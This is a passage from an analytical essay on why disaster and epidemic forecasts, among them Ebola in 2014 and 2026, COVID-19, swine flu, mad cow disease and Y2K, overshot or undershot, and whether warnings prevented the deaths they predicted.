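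The figure of 100,000 swine flu cases was a guess. When a reporter asked for an estimate at a briefing on 15 May, an official answered "probably upwards of maybe 100,000", according to the transcript from CDC (2009). He was talking about everyone with flu, and only about half of the flu viruses that laboratories were finding were the new strain. A week later CDC had counted 6,552 confirmed and probable cases, about three times as many as predicted. The predictions were much further below the total number of infections, which Tim Germann, a modeller at Los Alamos, believed had reached a few hundred thousand by early June, according to Avian Flu Diary's *model behavior* (2009).

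One of the two swine flu teams had called its number a worst case because it assumed that nobody would try to contain the virus. Northwestern University's *Computational quantitative projections for H1N1 flu dynamics in the United States* (2009) explains that the team projected 1,700 cases within four days of the first alert, then raised this to 40,000 within a week and to about 90,000 by 9 May. Its leader, Dirk Brockmann, blamed Mexican case counts that were "orders of magnitude" too low. The model correctly identified which states would be hot spots.

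The first COVID-19 forecasts were also too low in some cases and too high in others. Nadella and colleagues cite a forecast whose worst case for Italy was 50,562 cases by the end of May 2020, when there were over 230,000. They also cite a projection of 190,000 cases in Wuhan by April, but the official count in mid-May was about 50,000.

### Small errors in the growth rate

If cases double every T days, then after h days they have multiplied by

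2^(h/T)

Over 90 days, cases that double every 9 days increase about 1,000-fold, while cases that double every 25 days increase about 12-fold. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, confirmed cases doubled about every nine days early on and about every 25 days between mid-June and late August. Laboratories in Congo had confirmed 515 cases by 6 June. By early September the count was around 6,500, compared with the more than 500,000 that the faster rate would have produced and the 6,200 or so that the slower rate would have.

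Even an unbiased forecaster who admits to not knowing the growth rate, and so averages over the possibilities, will sometimes produce an enormous overestimate. If the two doubling times are equally likely, the average outcome is a 518-fold increase, which is about half the true figure if growth is fast and 43 times the true figure if it is slow.

Error also grows with time. *Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak* (Carias, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 papers and found that forecasts less than two months ahead tended to be more accurate than those more than ten weeks ahead. The exceptions were simple statistical models with a built-in slowdown in the growth of cases. Two of these models gave the most reliable case numbers, but they could not be used to estimate the effect of treatment units or safer burials. Officials deciding how many beds to build needed a more complicated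 model, and the data for it did not exist.

Some epidemics grow more slowly than exponentially almost from the start. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, recommend models that allow for this. A common version is:

new cases per day = rC^p

C is the number of cases so far, and r controls how fast that number grows. Growth is exponential if p is 1, but if p is smaller, the doubling time keeps getting longer. The table shows two invented epidemics that both start with 100 cases and ten new ones a day.

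| Days later | Total cases if p = 1 | Total cases if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 225 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 625 |
| 60 | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 810,000 | 3,000 |

The totals differ by about a fifth after ten days, a gap that a few late reports could hide, but after 90 days one total is 270 times the other.

In West Africa, local Ebola outbreaks levelled off after a few rounds of infection, but they began at different times, so the national totals looked exponential. Chowell and colleagues note that WHO's district figures became public only in November 2014, after the main surge. They attribute the levelling off partly to spread among relatives, since more than 70 per cent of infections can occur within families or extended families, and a patient at home soon has no relatives left to infect. AIDS in the United States also grew more slowly than exponentially, which helps to explain why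 Morgan and Curran's quadratic curve was so accurate. Pandemic influenza comes much closer to exponential growth.

### People who infect nobody, and people who infect dozens

A reproduction number is an average, but the number of people each patient infects varies widely. In the West African Ebola epidemic, 3 per cent of patients may have caused up to 61 per cent of infections, according to *Sudan virus disease super-spreading, Uganda, 2022*. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen, 2023) reports that 10 to 20 per cent of people infected with COVID-19 caused about 80 per cent of new infections.

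Epidemiologists measure this inequality with a number called k, which is small when a few people do most of the infecting. It was 0.1 to 0.2 for COVID-19 and is usually about 1 or higher for influenza. In the standard model, the probability q that the chain of infections from a single case dies out is the smallest positive solution of

q = [1 + R0(1 − q)/k]^(−k)

The results for an R0 of 3 are:

| Variation between people | Share who infect nobody | Chance that one case starts a lasting outbreak |
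|---|---|---|
| Chance alone (k very large) | 5% | 94% |
| k = 1 | 25% | 67% |
| k = 0.16, as for SARS | 62% | 24% |

The last figure matches the one in *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. Even if the average number of people each case infects is the same, one imported case might almost always start an epidemic or usually fail to start one. Luck matters less as cases accumulate. With ten separate cases and a k of 0.16, the chance that at least one chain of transmission survives is 93 per cent.

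Data from an outbreak's first weeks can also exaggerate how fast it will grow, because outbreaks that last long enough for anyone to notice them are more likely to have begun with someone who infected many people.

A model that treats everyone alike will also usually overestimate the size of an epidemic. *The Final Size of a Serious Epidemic* states that, for a given R0, superspreading generally leads to fewer total cases. Superspreading also makes an outbreak easier to control, according to Nielsen and colleagues, because closing places such as bars and concert halls prevents one person from infecting dozens there. But forecasters can't lower every estimate by the same proportion, because superspreaders with many contacts tend to catch the disease early, after which growth slows, while those whose bodies release more virus may keep appearing throughout the epidemic. Bongaarts disagreed with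 Anderson's team over a similar point about AIDS in Africa.

### Fear and relaxation

A model with a fixed reproduction number doesn't account for people becoming more cautious as a disease spreads. In *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) made new six-week forecasts every week. The forecasts that assumed no change in control efforts were repeatedly too high for Liberia. In a study of the 2009 swine flu, Yoo, Kasajima and Bhattacharya found that a forecasting model fitted better once it included people's efforts to avoid infection.

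It is much harder to predict how strongly people will react. *Modeling the effect of comprehensive interventions on Ebola virus transmission* estimates what would have happened if people in West Africa had responded 30 per cent more strongly to news of the epidemic. A stronger response to reported deaths would have made the epidemic 22 per cent smaller in Liberia and 18 per cent smaller in Guinea, but only 0.3 per cent smaller in Sierra Leone. A stronger response to reported cases would have made it 23 per cent smaller in Sierra Leone but only 2 per cent smaller in Liberia. These figures are model estimates, not direct measurements. Still, if three neighbouring countries with the same virus can differ this much, modellers can't safely assume that fear will change people's behaviour in a new epidemic as it did in the last one.

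People also become less cautious when deaths fall. They go back to work and see their friends, so forecasts that assumed they would stay at home turn out too low. This was one reason IHME's early COVID-19 forecasts were wrong. Sometimes a forecast frightens people into preventing what it predicted.

### Missing cases and correction factors

Early counts can make a forecast too low or too high, depending on how the forecaster uses them. Suppose a new virus has infected 1,000 people, doctors have found only the 100 sickest, and five have died. The apparent fatality rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate is 0.5 per cent. A forecaster who projects the count forward will predict a tenth of the true number of infections. One who assumes that the virus will infect a third of the population, as in earlier pandemics, and applies the 5 per cent rate will predict ten times too many deaths.

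Both mistakes happened in 2009, the first in Brockmann's projection and the second in the British government's worst case.

One way to correct an incomplete count is to work backwards from deaths. If deaths follow symptoms by a fixed delay, the number of people who have fallen ill so far is roughly

deaths × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) ÷ fatality rate

For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Ruth McCabe and colleagues assumed a delay of 11.37 days, a doubling time of 7, 10 or 14 days and a fatality rate of 26, 33 or 40 per cent, according to Scientific American. With these values, 100 deaths could mean between 440 and nearly 1,200 cases. The uncertainty was greater when modellers started from infected travellers. In its report of 20 May, Imperial College London (2026) estimated 309 cases under one set of assumptions (range 38 to 858) and 617 under another (range 76 to 1,718).

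Any error in the correction for unreported cases carries over into the forecast, as it did in the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases. In June 2026, ECDC cited a range for hidden infections in Congo so wide that two forecasters using opposite ends of it would have had starting estimates more than threefold apart, before making any assumption about growth.

Forecasts also take time to reach readers. Chretien and colleagues found that papers with Ebola forecasts typically appeared 50 days after the last data they used. In an epidemic that doubles every 20 days, cases multiply almost sixfold in that time.

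### Why warn of something unlikely?

A false alarm usually costs much less than an unexpected disaster. A £1 billion precaution that would prevent a £100 billion disaster is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent.

Suppose a government faces 100 separate threats of this kind, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, and takes the precaution every time. On average, 95 threats come to nothing and five would have been disasters, so the government spends £100 billion and avoids £500 billion of losses. It was right to act each time, even though most of the alarms were false. A run of 20 alarms without a disaster would not be unusual, since its probability is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent.

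A precaution does less good if false alarms have led people to ignore warnings. In 2009 American officials wanted to keep the public alert to swine flu "without crying wolf too many times", according to a New York Times report reproduced by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). If public scepticism meant that the £1 billion precaution prevented only a fifth of the damage, its expected benefit would be £1 billion, and the government would only break even.

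Being unprepared for a disaster can do far more harm than preparing for one that never comes. That justifies taking precautions, but not overstating the odds. The odds that advisers gave privately in 1976 might have justified making a vaccine, but not Mathews's flat prediction of a million deaths. Someone who says there is a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic, and prepares for it, has not made a mistake if none comes. Ehrlich can't use this defence either, because he said the famines were certain.

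Officials may also worry more about being blamed for a missed disaster than for a false alarm, although David Sencer lost his job at the CDC after a false alarm.

### How the highest number reaches the headline

Suppose 20 research groups forecast the same epidemic. Their forecasts are unbiased but typically off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, the highest of the 20 forecasts will typically be about eight times too high. Readers who hear only about the highest forecast will conclude that scientists exaggerate.

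Press reports can also emphasize the highest figure in a forecast. A trade magazine reported 136,000, an upper limit for mad cow deaths, as an estimate. In August 2009 a news report reproduced by Security Debrief opened with "Up to 90,000 deaths from swine flu in the United States", the top of the presidential advisers' range. The figures got a lot of coverage, and CDC officials urged caution the next day.

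Scientists also treat upper limits and conditional estimates as simple predictions. Nadella and colleagues begin their review by describing expert forecasts of up to 200 million deaths from bird flu and 50,000 from mad cow disease as drastic overpredictions. But the 50,000 was an upper limit, and the bird flu figure was for a pandemic that has not occurred.

Leaving out a condition doesn't always make a number more alarming. Northwestern University's *Media Coverage* lists the headlines about Brockmann's first projection. One television station's website ran "Worst-Case Model: 1,700 U.S. Flu Cases", while National Public Radio ran "Swine Flu Simulation Predicts 1,700 Cases By June". The second headline omitted that this was the worst case, and it would have falsely reassured anyone who believed it.

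Studies suggest that news coverage favours danger. *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (Towers, Afzal and colleagues, 2015) describes how Ebola dominated American news in October 2014, although the country had only four confirmed cases by the end of the month. *The corona chronicles* examined online headlines in Italy, the United States and South Africa during the first month of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that most emphasised consequences such as deaths and disruption. Those consequences were severe, so the emphasis wasn't necessarily exaggeration.

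Other research describes more careful reporting. *Welcome to the era of vague news* found that COVID-19 stories about models often mentioned prediction errors, and that some compared rival forecasts and explained why they differed. *Domesticating models*, a study of the British press, describes a February 2020 Daily Telegraph article that disputed reports of a 20 per cent fatality rate on the grounds that China was testing only the most severe cases. The press later became more interested in the government's reasonable worst-case scenario.

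### Do forecasters gain from alarm?

Critics often suspect that forecasters exaggerate on purpose. Matt Ridley calls modern society "apocaholic", according to Physics Today's *Chronic hype criticized in media warnings of catastrophe* (2012). Others accuse particular groups of wanting money, attention or political change.

There is evidence of financial interests. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* points to vaccine makers' commercial interest in epidemics, and some of the experts behind WHO's influenza guidance had taken money from drug companies. But these interests don't prove influence, and Fineberg's committee found no sign that they affected the 2009 declaration. Chin's accusation that UNAIDS inflated its figures partly to raise money has a similar weakness.

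The best evidence comes from the CDC's AIDS campaign, which was followed by the extra prevention money its designers had hoped for. But the exaggeration was in the advertising, and the CDC's forecasts of cases in those years were among the most accurate in the record.

An alarming forecast can also help a career if, as Ioannidis and his co-authors suspected, journals prefer extreme numbers. But Ghani's group kept cutting its upper limit for mad cow deaths, and the CDC lowered its Ebola correction factors during the epidemic. Forecasters who mainly wanted attention would probably have defended their high numbers.

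Forecasters reply that alarm was useful. Chowell and colleagues write that the dire early estimates for Ebola were probably the catalyst for a strong international response and "had an important role for advocacy". Aaron King, who had criticised the methods behind those estimates, also said they alerted the world "quite rightly" to a serious situation, according to Infection Control Today's *Faulty Modeling Studies Led to Overstated Predictions of Ebola Outbreak* (2015). This is a reasonable defence of speaking up, but it also gives critics some support, because a modeller who thinks a frightening number will save lives has less reason to look for the mistake that made it too high. Alessandro Vespignani, one of Chowell's co-authors, had produced an Ebola projection that was too high, though none of this shows that anyone raised a number deliberately.

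Ideology is the motive hardest to separate from honest belief. Ehrlich wanted governments to limit population growth, and his forecast supported that policy, but he may have wanted the policy because he believed the forecast. People who offer reassurance can also have interests. The British government had a beef industry to protect when it told the public that beef was probably safe. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had believed what they said and had been too worried about causing a panic.

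A general wish to exaggerate can't explain forecasts that were too low, such as the British experts' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 or the WHO panel's forecast of HIV infections by 2000.

Ridley also offers a cultural explanation. He groups modern fears under four new horsemen of the apocalypse (chemicals, diseases, people and resources). In the Book of Revelation, horsemen bring war, famine and death to a sinful world. Some modern warnings have a similar plot, in which humans misbehave, nature punishes them and little time remains to repent. Preston's idea of a planet defending itself fits that plot, as does the belief that AIDS was a punishment. Ehrlich also moved back the dates of the famines he predicted, much as prophets have done when the world didn't end on schedule.

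Forecasts of mass death do resemble the old story, but the resemblance explains little about where the numbers came from. The CDC's Ebola projection was too high because of the doubling time and correction factor it used. The old story may better explain which warnings people remember and repeat. It doesn't help us judge whether a warning is true, since AIDS fitted the story well and has killed about 44 million people.

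## Did the warnings prevent the deaths they predicted?

When a predicted disaster doesn't come, forecasters often say that their warning prevented it. Treatment beds probably did avert tens of thousands of Ebola cases in Sierra Leone, and caution averted a great many COVID-19 deaths, but it is much harder to show that forecasts led to these measures. In Liberia, Ebola peaked around the week that the CDC published its projection of 1.4 million cases, too soon for the projection to have caused the decline.

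### The self-defeating forecast

A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it. The American sociologist Robert Merton discussed such forecasts in 1936, and in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) he used the term "suicidal prophecy" for them. Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, whereas a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. Epidemics are partly like the bank, because the people who spread a virus can react to a forecast even though the virus can't.

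The claim that a warning prevented the deaths it predicted is easy to misuse. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives mass starvation as an example, arguing that early warnings about population growth helped to spur advances in farming. It offers no evidence for this, and Ehrlich's warning, at least, came too late to have spurred those advances. Without evidence, the same explanation could excuse any failed forecast of disaster, since the forecaster could always say that the warning prevented it.

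If a warning prevented deaths, people must have changed what they did because of it, and before the decline began. Places that did less should also have fared worse. The evidence that people acted because of the warning is usually the weakest, because people who can see their neighbours dying may take precautions without hearing any forecast.

### Ebola in Liberia

The CDC's model implied that Liberia would have about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014 if nothing changed, but the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer used the same model in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015) to estimate how much of the difference was due to isolating patients. They concluded that from 23 September, 20 per cent of patients were in treatment units and 35 per cent in community care centres or similarly safe conditions. They then reran the model as if all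 these patients had stayed at home without precautions.

| Liberia, total cases by 31 October 2014 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Original projection, from data up to 28 August | 23,000 |
| Rerun with nobody isolated after 23 September | 15,300 |
| Model's estimate of what happened | 6,200 |
| Reported | 6,525 |

The rerun added 9,097 cases, about 55 per cent of the gap between the projection and the count. Isolation after 23 September can't explain the rest. Even with nobody isolated after that date, the rerun produced a third fewer cases than the original projection, which had assumed that 18 per cent of patients were isolated or taking precautions. Before 23 September, cases had probably grown more slowly than the CDC projected.

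The 55 per cent is also uncertain, because Washington and Meltzer adjusted the percentage of patients in each setting until the model's curve matched the reported cases, rather than counting the patients. With this method, they would have attributed a slowdown in cases to isolation and safer care even if it had another cause, such as people avoiding crowds.

Frieden and Damon (2015) wrote in *Ebola in West Africa* that the CDC's projection was "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the American and global response. This is plausible. Jeremy Konyndyk, who ran the American aid agency's Ebola response, said models were one reason officials had expected to beat the epidemic by providing enough treatment beds.

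But most of the help came too late to cause the decline. According to The New York Times' *Empty Ebola Clinics in Liberia Are Seen as Misstep* (2015), the outbreak peaked one week after President Obama announced the American plan, and about 90 per cent of American aid came after cases had begun to drop. Ten of the 11 treatment units that the American military built opened after 22 December. The 11 units treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine of the units treated none.

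Residents of Monrovia had started organising long before that. In the neighbourhood where the city's outbreak began, 200 volunteers formed a task force in July, bought chlorine and buckets, and monitored the sick. Amos Marjohn, who led a task force in another neighbourhood, told the Times that "there was no one coming in" to help. Existing treatment centres and burial teams also helped. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that in late September, before the recorded decline in Monrovia, health workers isolated many patients and removed bodies promptly.

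In Lofa County, in the north, cases peaked in the week of 18 to 24 August, a month before the CDC published its projection. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) tried to work out why in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*. On 10 August, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had moved patients from a centre designed for ten people, but holding up to 40, into a new one with 100 beds. The share of sick people who sought treatment also roughly doubled during the outbreak, and much of that increase seems to have come before health promotion teams began their main campaign.

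Funk's team estimated that Lofa would have had 1.4 times as many cases if the centre had stayed at 40 beds, and 1.9 times as many if people had remained as reluctant to seek treatment as before. The ranges are wide (1.0 to 2.8 for the beds and 1.0 to 109 for treatment-seeking), so the study can't show whether the extra beds or the change in treatment-seeking mattered more. Foreign help mattered in Lofa, but it had arrived before the famous projection.

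Frieden and Damon also argued that the CDC's projection for a strong response came true. The CDC projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015, and they estimated that there were actually 8,500 to 24,000. The ranges match well, but the CDC's projection of daily cases after a prompt start to the response was far too high.

Tolbert Nyenswah, who led the Liberian government's response, still defended the empty units, telling WGBH's *What should Liberia do with its empty Ebola treatment units?* (2015) that Liberia had asked for them. Konyndyk compared them to fire stations, which a country needs before it knows where a fire will start. Both are reasonable defences of the decision to build the units, but units with no patients did not prevent the predicted 1.4 million cases.

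### Ebola in Sierra Leone, and safe burials

Sierra Leone is a better example of successful prevention. Its Ebola epidemic peaked in November 2014, at over 500 confirmed cases a week, while the government, Britain and charities were opening beds that eventually numbered more than 2,700. In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues modelled 12 districts separately. They let the rate of spread outside treatment centres change over time, so that they did not automatically attribute every fall in cases to the beds. Then they ran the model again without the additional beds.

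The beds had averted an estimated 56,600 cases by early February 2015 (range 48,300 to 84,500). That range understates the uncertainty, because the estimate assumes that health workers learned of 60 per cent of cases. It falls to 29,200 if the share was 40 per cent and rises to 148,000 if it was 80 per cent.

The CDC projected fewer than 30,000 reported cases in Sierra Leone by 20 January, and officials recorded about 10,000. If 60 per cent of the averted cases would have been reported, the beds prevented about 34,000 reported cases, more than enough to explain the gap. However, nearly all of the cases the CDC projected were in Liberia.

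The study also supports the CDC's warning about delay. Kucharski's team calculated that opening the same beds four weeks earlier would have averted another 12,500 cases. It is harder to tell whether the forecasts led to the beds opening sooner, since governments could also see case counts rising.

Safe burials helped in all three countries. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* (Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues, 2017) investigated 45 burials in which relatives or neighbours had handled the body. An average of 2.58 people per burial may have caught the virus. The researchers multiplied their estimates of infections per burial by the number of infected bodies Red Cross teams had buried, and concluded that the teams had averted 1,411 to 10,452 cases.

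The range is wide partly because 46 per cent of the people who touched a body had also cared for the patient before death, so nobody could tell when they had been infected. The calculation also leaves out anyone those people would have gone on to infect, so it could be too low. Even the highest figure is about a third of the number of cases in the epidemic, far too small to explain a gap of more than a million.

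### COVID-19 and the three million deaths

The best-known estimate of deaths prevented in the pandemic came from Seth Flaxman and his colleagues, many of them members of the Imperial College group behind Report 9. They concluded that restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by early May 2020, and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81 per cent. According to *The coronavirus response*, an article critical of the Imperial models, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

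Flaxman's team worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate the reproduction number in each country. In their model, this number could change only when a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools or ordering a lockdown. If people had started staying home a few days earlier out of fear, the model would have attributed the resulting fall in transmission to a government measure. The team therefore assumed that restrictions caused the decline and estimated only the size of their effects.

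The estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented also depends on what would otherwise have happened. That many deaths would be 0.8 per cent of the roughly 375 million people in the 11 countries. With a death rate of about 0.9 per cent of infected people, nearly everyone would have had to catch the virus by early May. This could have happened only if people had carried on as normal while hospitals overflowed.

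Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that the reproduction number also falls when people change their behaviour voluntarily and when fewer people are left to infect. The first objection is strong, but the second matters much less for the spring of 2020, because a national survey found antibodies in only about 5 per cent of people in Spain, one of the worst-hit countries.

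Later studies tried to separate the effect of voluntary caution from that of the law. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of them. People started staying away before the orders took effect, and they stayed away more in places with more deaths. That suggests they were responding to deaths nearby as well as to forecasts.

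*The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) compared Sweden, which relied mainly on recommendations, with a "synthetic" Sweden, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it before the lockdowns. The paper estimated that a mandatory lockdown could have avoided up to about 4,400 deaths between late February and the end of September 2020. Sweden recorded about 6,000 COVID-19 deaths in that period, so a lockdown could have made a large difference.

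Report 9's assumptions, applied to Sweden's 10 million people, give roughly 75,000 deaths if nobody had changed their behaviour. Sweden avoided most of those deaths without a lockdown, through voluntary caution, official advice and milder rules such as a ban on large gatherings. Lockdowns may therefore have saved many lives, but they may not explain most of the gap between the deaths projected with no change in behaviour and the actual deaths. Nobody has established how much of the voluntary caution came from forecasts and how much from news of deaths in Italy or closer to home.

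### The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a useful test of whether warnings prevented harm because it had a fixed date and some countries prepared much less than others. Many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) reports that some economists and executives feared a recession or even fatal catastrophes. A document from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of chips built into equipment might fail. With up to 25 billion chips installed, as many as 750 million could have failed.

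Preparing for the Y2K computer bug cost about $300 billion worldwide, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Baptist Press cited news reports of $500 to $600 billion. When the year 2000 arrived, there were only scattered faults, including one that disabled a Pentagon satellite intelligence system for a few hours.

Countries that had done little to prepare for Y2K fared about as well as those that had done more. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported that Italy started its national programme only in January 1999, when a minister admitted it was "a little late", and that just six of the four dozen countries in sub-Saharan Africa had government-backed programmes. South Korea, Russia and many small businesses also did little, according to The Conversation. Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international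 Y2K group, had expected "some significant blowouts". In a news report reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, she said the question of why late starters had escaped was "plaguing all of us".

Defenders of the spending have two fair answers. The Conversation argues that software companies distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had prepared little. Newsday adds that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did. If one company repairs a program that millions of customers use, the customers who did nothing are not a proper comparison group.

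The first answer does not work for the built-in chips, though. The Conversation itself says that faulty hardware had to be replaced, so a software update sent from California could not have repaired an old controller in a Russian power station. If 1 to 3 per cent of such chips had been about to fail in dangerous ways, countries that replaced few of them should have had serious accidents. The programming fault was real and repairs prevented many failures, but the worst fears were probably exaggerated and some of the money was wasted.

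### A warning that did not stop the outbreak

On 5 June 2026 the CDC published a projection that Ebola cases in central Africa could pass 20,000 within three months if health workers isolated few patients. The warning made headlines, and at the time laboratories in Congo had confirmed only about 500 cases. By 2 December they had confirmed 12,550, and the virus was still spreading.

The response may still have prevented cases, since growth slowed over the summer. But even after a warning, health workers can't isolate patients whom armed groups keep them from reaching, or give a vaccine that doesn't exist. Even a prominent warning is therefore not enough to show that prevention followed. The CDC's projection may have been too high simply because the model overestimated how fast the virus spreads, rather than because people acted on the projection.

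### Which gaps does prevention explain?

| Gap between warning and outcome | How much prevention explains | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Most | Isolation and quarantine stopped the virus |
| Ebola in Sierra Leone, 2014–15 | Probably all | Beds opened before and during the decline |
| Ebola in Liberia, 2014–15 | Part | Isolation helped, but growth had already slowed |
| COVID-19, projections with no change | Most | People took precautions, with and without laws |
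| Year 2000 computer problem | Part | Repairs worked, but unprepared places also did well |
| AIDS worldwide, Koop's forecast | Almost none | Far fewer people were infected than expected |
| Mad cow disease, upper limits | Almost none | Most victims were infected before the forecasts |
| Swine flu, 1976 and 2009 | Little or none | One virus did not spread and the other was mild |
| Famine in the 1970s | Little, for Ehrlich's warning | The new crops were already spreading |

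SARS offers the best evidence that a warning prevented deaths. WHO's alert came before most of the control measures. Toronto hospitals relaxed their precautions in May 2003, when the outbreak seemed to be over, and a second wave followed.

Forecasts of slow diseases are much less likely to prevent the deaths they predict. Britain's controls on cattle feed and meat prevented deaths from mad cow disease, but they came into force years before anyone published the large forecasts, and the modellers had already allowed for them. HIV treatment came too late to explain the error in Koop's forecast.

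## What do past failures say about the next warning?

Past failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that millions of people will die, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular danger is small. Matt Ridley made the best-known argument for doubting new warnings on the grounds that old ones failed, but in March 2020 he set that argument aside and warned that COVID-19 was a real threat.

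### Ridley's list

Ridley's *A history of failed predictions of doom*, a longer version of his 2012 Wired essay, lists sixteen fears from the previous fifty years, including famine, nuclear winter, mad cow disease and killer bees. He writes that all of them "turned out to be exaggerated".

Ridley accepts that some of the predictions came partly true and that action prevented others from doing so. But he argues that experts in unrelated fields kept predicting disaster with great confidence, erred in the same direction and did not become more cautious. Most people would stop trusting a financial adviser with that record. He thinks this happens because forecasters underestimate how well people adapt. When oil becomes expensive, engineers learn to drill in new ways, and when food runs short, breeders raise yields. If he is right, the predictions didn't fail by chance, and similar ones will keep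 failing.

He applied the same reasoning to disease and concluded that a new global pandemic was "growing less likely, not more". He argued that people were moving to cities, away from wild animals, that infections spread through casual contact tended to be mild, and that laboratories were getting faster at making vaccines. COVID-19 arrived eight years later. He was right about the vaccines, which were ready within a year.

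*Reasons to be cheerful*, a set of slides by Ridley from about the same time, compares expected deaths with actual ones on a slide headed "Pandemics that weren't".

| Disease | Expected deaths, according to Ridley | Actual deaths, according to Ridley | What the expected figure was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola and hantavirus | "??" | tens | No forecast |
| Mad cow disease in humans | up to 136,000 (UK government) | 176 | Upper limit of an academic range that began at 63 |
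| SARS | millions (WHO) | 774 | Ridley cites no document |
| Bird flu | 2–7.4 million (WHO) | about 200 | Estimate for a pandemic that has not happened |

None of the four rows shows a forecast that missed. The 176 deaths from mad cow disease were within the published range, which Ridley's essay correctly credits to a study and not to the government. WHO's bird flu estimate was for a virus that spreads between people, but most of the 200 dead caught it from birds. The figure of 200 was also out of date, because WHO had confirmed 282 deaths by the end of 2009. "Tens" was too low for Ebola even then, since the 1995 outbreak in Kikwit alone killed 254 people. Still, Ridley was right that none of these diseases had caused deaths on the scale many people feared.

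A reply in Grist objected that Ridley set the standard for an apocalypse so high that almost any warning could be called exaggerated. Even the influenza of 1918, which killed about 3 per cent of humanity, would not meet it. Carbon Commentary's *Matt Ridley says we are apocalypse junkies* checked a similar 1997 article in the Economist, which had mocked fears of scarce metals. The price of copper more than quadrupled over the next 15 years. This undermines the magazine's reassurance about prices, but it does little to support the predictions of doom, because the metals did not run out. Carbon Commentary's better example was the ozone layer, which has begun to recover since governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it, although Ridley doubted that the ban had achieved anything.

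When COVID-19 appeared, several commentators reasoned from the earlier scares. Clark, in *There's no need to panic about coronavirus*, recalled how few people bird flu had killed after the warnings of 2005. Malik (2020), in *Pandemics threaten more than our health*, was more careful. He compared the roughly 250 COVID-19 deaths by then with the half a million that ordinary flu causes each year, but he expected the COVID-19 toll to rise and told readers to take the risk seriously.

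In *Coronavirus is the wolf on the loose*, Ridley looked at the virus instead, pointing out that it killed about 1 per cent of the people it infected, usually left them well enough to go out and meet others, and had already crossed many borders. He thought it would probably kill hundreds of thousands. His estimate was far too low, but it was a better guide than the death toll from bird flu. The blogger Thersites (2020) complained that the "normally calm and sane" Ridley seemed to be giving in to alarmism.

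Ridley has since returned to doubting most such warnings. He wrote in the Spectator that mpox and bird flu were unlikely to go global "if we are careful", but made an exception for viruses that laboratories had adapted to infect human cells. Mpox did reach more than 100 countries from 2022, though it killed far fewer people than COVID-19.

### Ten failures in a row

Suppose that every warning has the same chance p of coming true and that the warnings are independent. The chance that ten in a row fail is

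(1 − p)^10

If each warning independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that ten in a row fail is (1 − p)^10. When p is 26 per cent, this is 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis at 95 per cent confidence. A higher p would make ten failures less likely than that, so ten failures are consistent with a chance of up to about 26 per cent that the next warning is right. For n failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

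| Failures in a row | Highest chance per warning that they leave open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, so the chance is probably lower. A common rule of thumb, which initially treats every value of p as equally plausible, gives a chance of one in twelve, or about 8 per cent, after ten failures. That supports Ridley's doubts, but an 8 per cent chance of millions of deaths would still justify a lot of preparation.

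Real warnings aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. Ehrlich and the Paddock brothers both predicted famine from the same population growth and the same Indian harvests, so their two failures count as closer to one. The fears about swine flu in 1976 and bird flu in 2005 both drew on the 1918 pandemic. If Ridley's sixteen failures amounted to only three independent ones, the limit would rise from 17 to 63 per cent.

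Warnings also differ in how likely they are to come true. Killer bees were never going to kill millions of people, whereas influenza has done so several times. Suppose that nine warnings in ten are baseless and the other one has an even chance of being right. The average chance is then 5 per cent, and ten warnings picked at random will all fail about 60 per cent of the time. Such a run of failures is almost no help in judging whether the next warning is baseless.

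A few weeks of good data about a danger can outweigh decades of false alarms about other things. Suppose the record suggests a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. Hospitals in two countries then fill up with patients, and suppose this is twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 19, or slightly better than even. The record still matters, because the same evidence would raise a starting chance of 1 per cent to only about 17 per cent.

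### The warnings that came true

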